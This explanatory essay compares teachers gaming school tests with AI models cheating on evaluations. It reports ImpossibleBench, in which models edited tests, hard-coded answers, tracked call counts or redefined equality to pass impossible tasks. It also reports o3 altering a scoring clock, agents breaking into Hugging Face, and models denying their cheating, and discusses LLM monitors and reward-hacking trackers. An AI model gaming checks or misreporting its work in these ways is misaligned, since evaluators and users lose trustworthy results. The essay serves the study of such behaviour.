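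### One test for rewards and another for measurement

Neal blamed coaching on tests that stay similar from year to year. He proposed using one test with no consequences to measure progress and a separate test to reward teachers.

The second test can have new questions and a new format every year only if the rewards don't depend on comparing scores between years. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Neal and fellow economist Gadi Barlevy solve this by using rankings. For example, officials might compare each pupil with ten pupils at other schools who started the year with similar scores. If the pupil beats seven of them, the teacher gets 70 points for that pupil, and her bonus depends on her class average. If next year's test is harder and everyone scores 20 marks lower, the rankings and bonuses stay the same. There is also no pass mark, so a teacher has a reason to help every pupil who could overtake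 someone.

A ranking can't show whether pupils in general are learning more. If every teacher improves equally, the average pupil still beats half of the comparison group, so Neal needs the other test as well. New questions also don't stop a teacher from altering answers. Altering them would even harm the class's next teacher, because her pupils would be compared with stronger ones.

Keeping the measuring test free of consequences is harder than it sounds, as Chicago's state test showed when newspapers compared schools by its results.

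Officials must also be willing to accept the second test's results. Koretz and Béguin describe a panel that considered how to use NAEP to check state results under No Child Left Behind. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should confirm growth on a state test, because the two tests might differ in format and difficulty. By that standard, New York's eighth-grade gains would have been confirmed, although they were nearly seven times as large as the gains on NAEP. The panel's reasoning also seems backwards, because the audit is meant to detect whether pupils can do the maths only in one format.

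### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Evaluators of AI systems can use tests that no honest answer can pass, so that every pass is evidence of cheating. This would be hard to justify in a school exam. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tests from two existing sets of programming tasks, in which a model writes code to fit a written description and automatic tests check the result.

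In some tasks, the researchers changed one expected answer. For example, the description might call for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the program classifies 7 as not prime. In other tasks, they kept the original test and added one that contradicts it, so no ordinary program could pass both. They told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests.

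On tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of faults in real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On simpler tasks from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of those with a changed answer. Some models edited the tests. Others treated 7 as a special case, or wrote a program that counted how often the tests had called it and gave a different answer the second time. A few redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods.

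Small changes to the set-up had a large effect on GPT-5. All these figures are for tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Tasks from | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Similar strict instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| A way to hand the task back to a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

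The option to hand the task back helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero for all the models tested, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still use the other tricks. Letting models try again after failing raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

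A cheating rate from this kind of test therefore describes a model together with its instructions and tools. It also describes the model's behavior when honest work can't succeed, which may be very different from its behavior when honest work is merely difficult. A model that passes a test with one changed answer might have treated the test as a better guide to the user's wishes than the description. That would still break the instructions, but it is less serious than trying to deceive someone. This explanation is less plausible for the contradictory tests.

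The method depends on the tasks being impossible. A language model made the changes, and the researchers discarded any changed SWE-bench task that the original solution or an empty one could pass. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

Evaluators can also try to cheat on their own test by submitting work that plainly doesn't solve the task and seeing what score it gets. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did this to several prominent benchmarks for AI agents and got near-perfect scores on most of them. Such an audit finds weaknesses in the grader, but it can't show whether any model's published score came from exploiting them. ImpossibleBench can show that a model will cheat, but not how much cheating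 has raised its score on other benchmarks.

### Reading how the work was done

A maths teacher who asks pupils to show their working can often tell how they got an answer. Evaluators can do much the same with an AI agent by recording its commands and, in many cases, its written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues mention a case reported by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which OpenAI's o3 altered the clock that the scoring program relied on. Someone who saw only the final score would have had no reason to suspect this.

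An evaluator who finds cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's measured ability. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length, succeeds honestly at four, fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 60% if they count as successes. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is shorter than these tasks if the rate is 40% and longer if it is 60%. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the rate changes the time horizon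 a lot.

No way of counting cheats is neutral. A model that cheated might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability, while counting cheats as successes credits it with tasks it may be unable to do. The two larger figures are also doubtful because METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Publishing all three figures at least lets readers see how much the result depends on how cheats are counted.

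Records can also show what an agent was trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers.

Reading long records takes time, so evaluators often use another language model to search them. Zhong and colleagues tested this on known cheating attempts. The monitoring models caught 86–89% of those on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. A monitor that flagged every attempt would catch 100%, so an evaluator also needs to know how often the monitor flags honest attempts.

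### How often do current models cheat?

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. It includes a test of reward hacking with 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
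|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate the top of this table from the bottom, but not to rank the top three. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Running the same scenarios more often would make the rates more precise but wouldn't show how the models behave in other situations.

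Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. UA.News describes these tests as separate from the tracker's 17 measures, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* counts them among the 17. The partnership doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia on reward hacking, where its models were among the worst.

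CheatBench, another new test, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives quite different figures. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest rate was 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3, so any OpenAI models in the comparison must have cheated at least that often, although OpenAI's models did best in Gray Swan's test. Grok and Gemini had high rates in both tests, with 78% and 75% in CheatBench. The broad contrast between those models and Claude looks fairly solid, but the percentages depend heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose.

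The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model's shortcut as cheating if it is banned or outside the task's scope. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, models look for a hidden piece of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, each from 475 runs. With that many runs, chance alone can move a rate by about three points either way, so the three OpenAI models may well cheat equally often.

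Asking the models did not help much. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that they failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. It also reports that the institute found no link between a model's ability and how often it cheats. Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in their test cheated less than an older one. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the training methods that the institute blames for the cheating may have changed between the studies.

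### When students prepare for the check

The main objection to all these methods is that students will learn the check too once it has consequences. Koretz and Béguin see this risk in their own proposal, because people who search old papers for patterns may find audit items that are in the test from the start. The evaluator can prepare several sets of audit items in advance and rotate them, or give the items to only a sample of pupils in the first year so that most pupils haven't seen them by the second year.

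The other methods have similar weaknesses. A teacher who knew Jacob and Levitt's method could scatter the altered answers instead of changing a single block, which made moderate cheating harder to catch in their simulation. A developer could train a model to stop and report a problem whenever two tests contradict each other. The model would then score better on impossible tasks but might still cheat on difficult tasks that have an honest solution.

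According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. If it does, developers will want a low rate, and the quickest way to get one may be to train models on situations resembling the 25 scenarios. Some of that training could make models more honest in general. To find out whether it did, Gray Swan would need to test them on scenarios that developers hadn't prepared for.

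Preparing for a check does little harm if the only practical way to prepare is to learn the subject. Koretz and Béguin argue that teachers gain little from hunting for patterns in audit items that have few obvious features in common. A pupil who might be asked about any kind of triangle has to learn the theorem. But somebody has to keep writing such varied questions, and the more they vary, the harder it is to tell whether this year's pupils did better than last year's.

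Koretz and Béguin want the audit items to discourage coaching as well as reveal it. That will work only if teachers care about the results on those items, but teachers who care have a reason to find out what the items look like.
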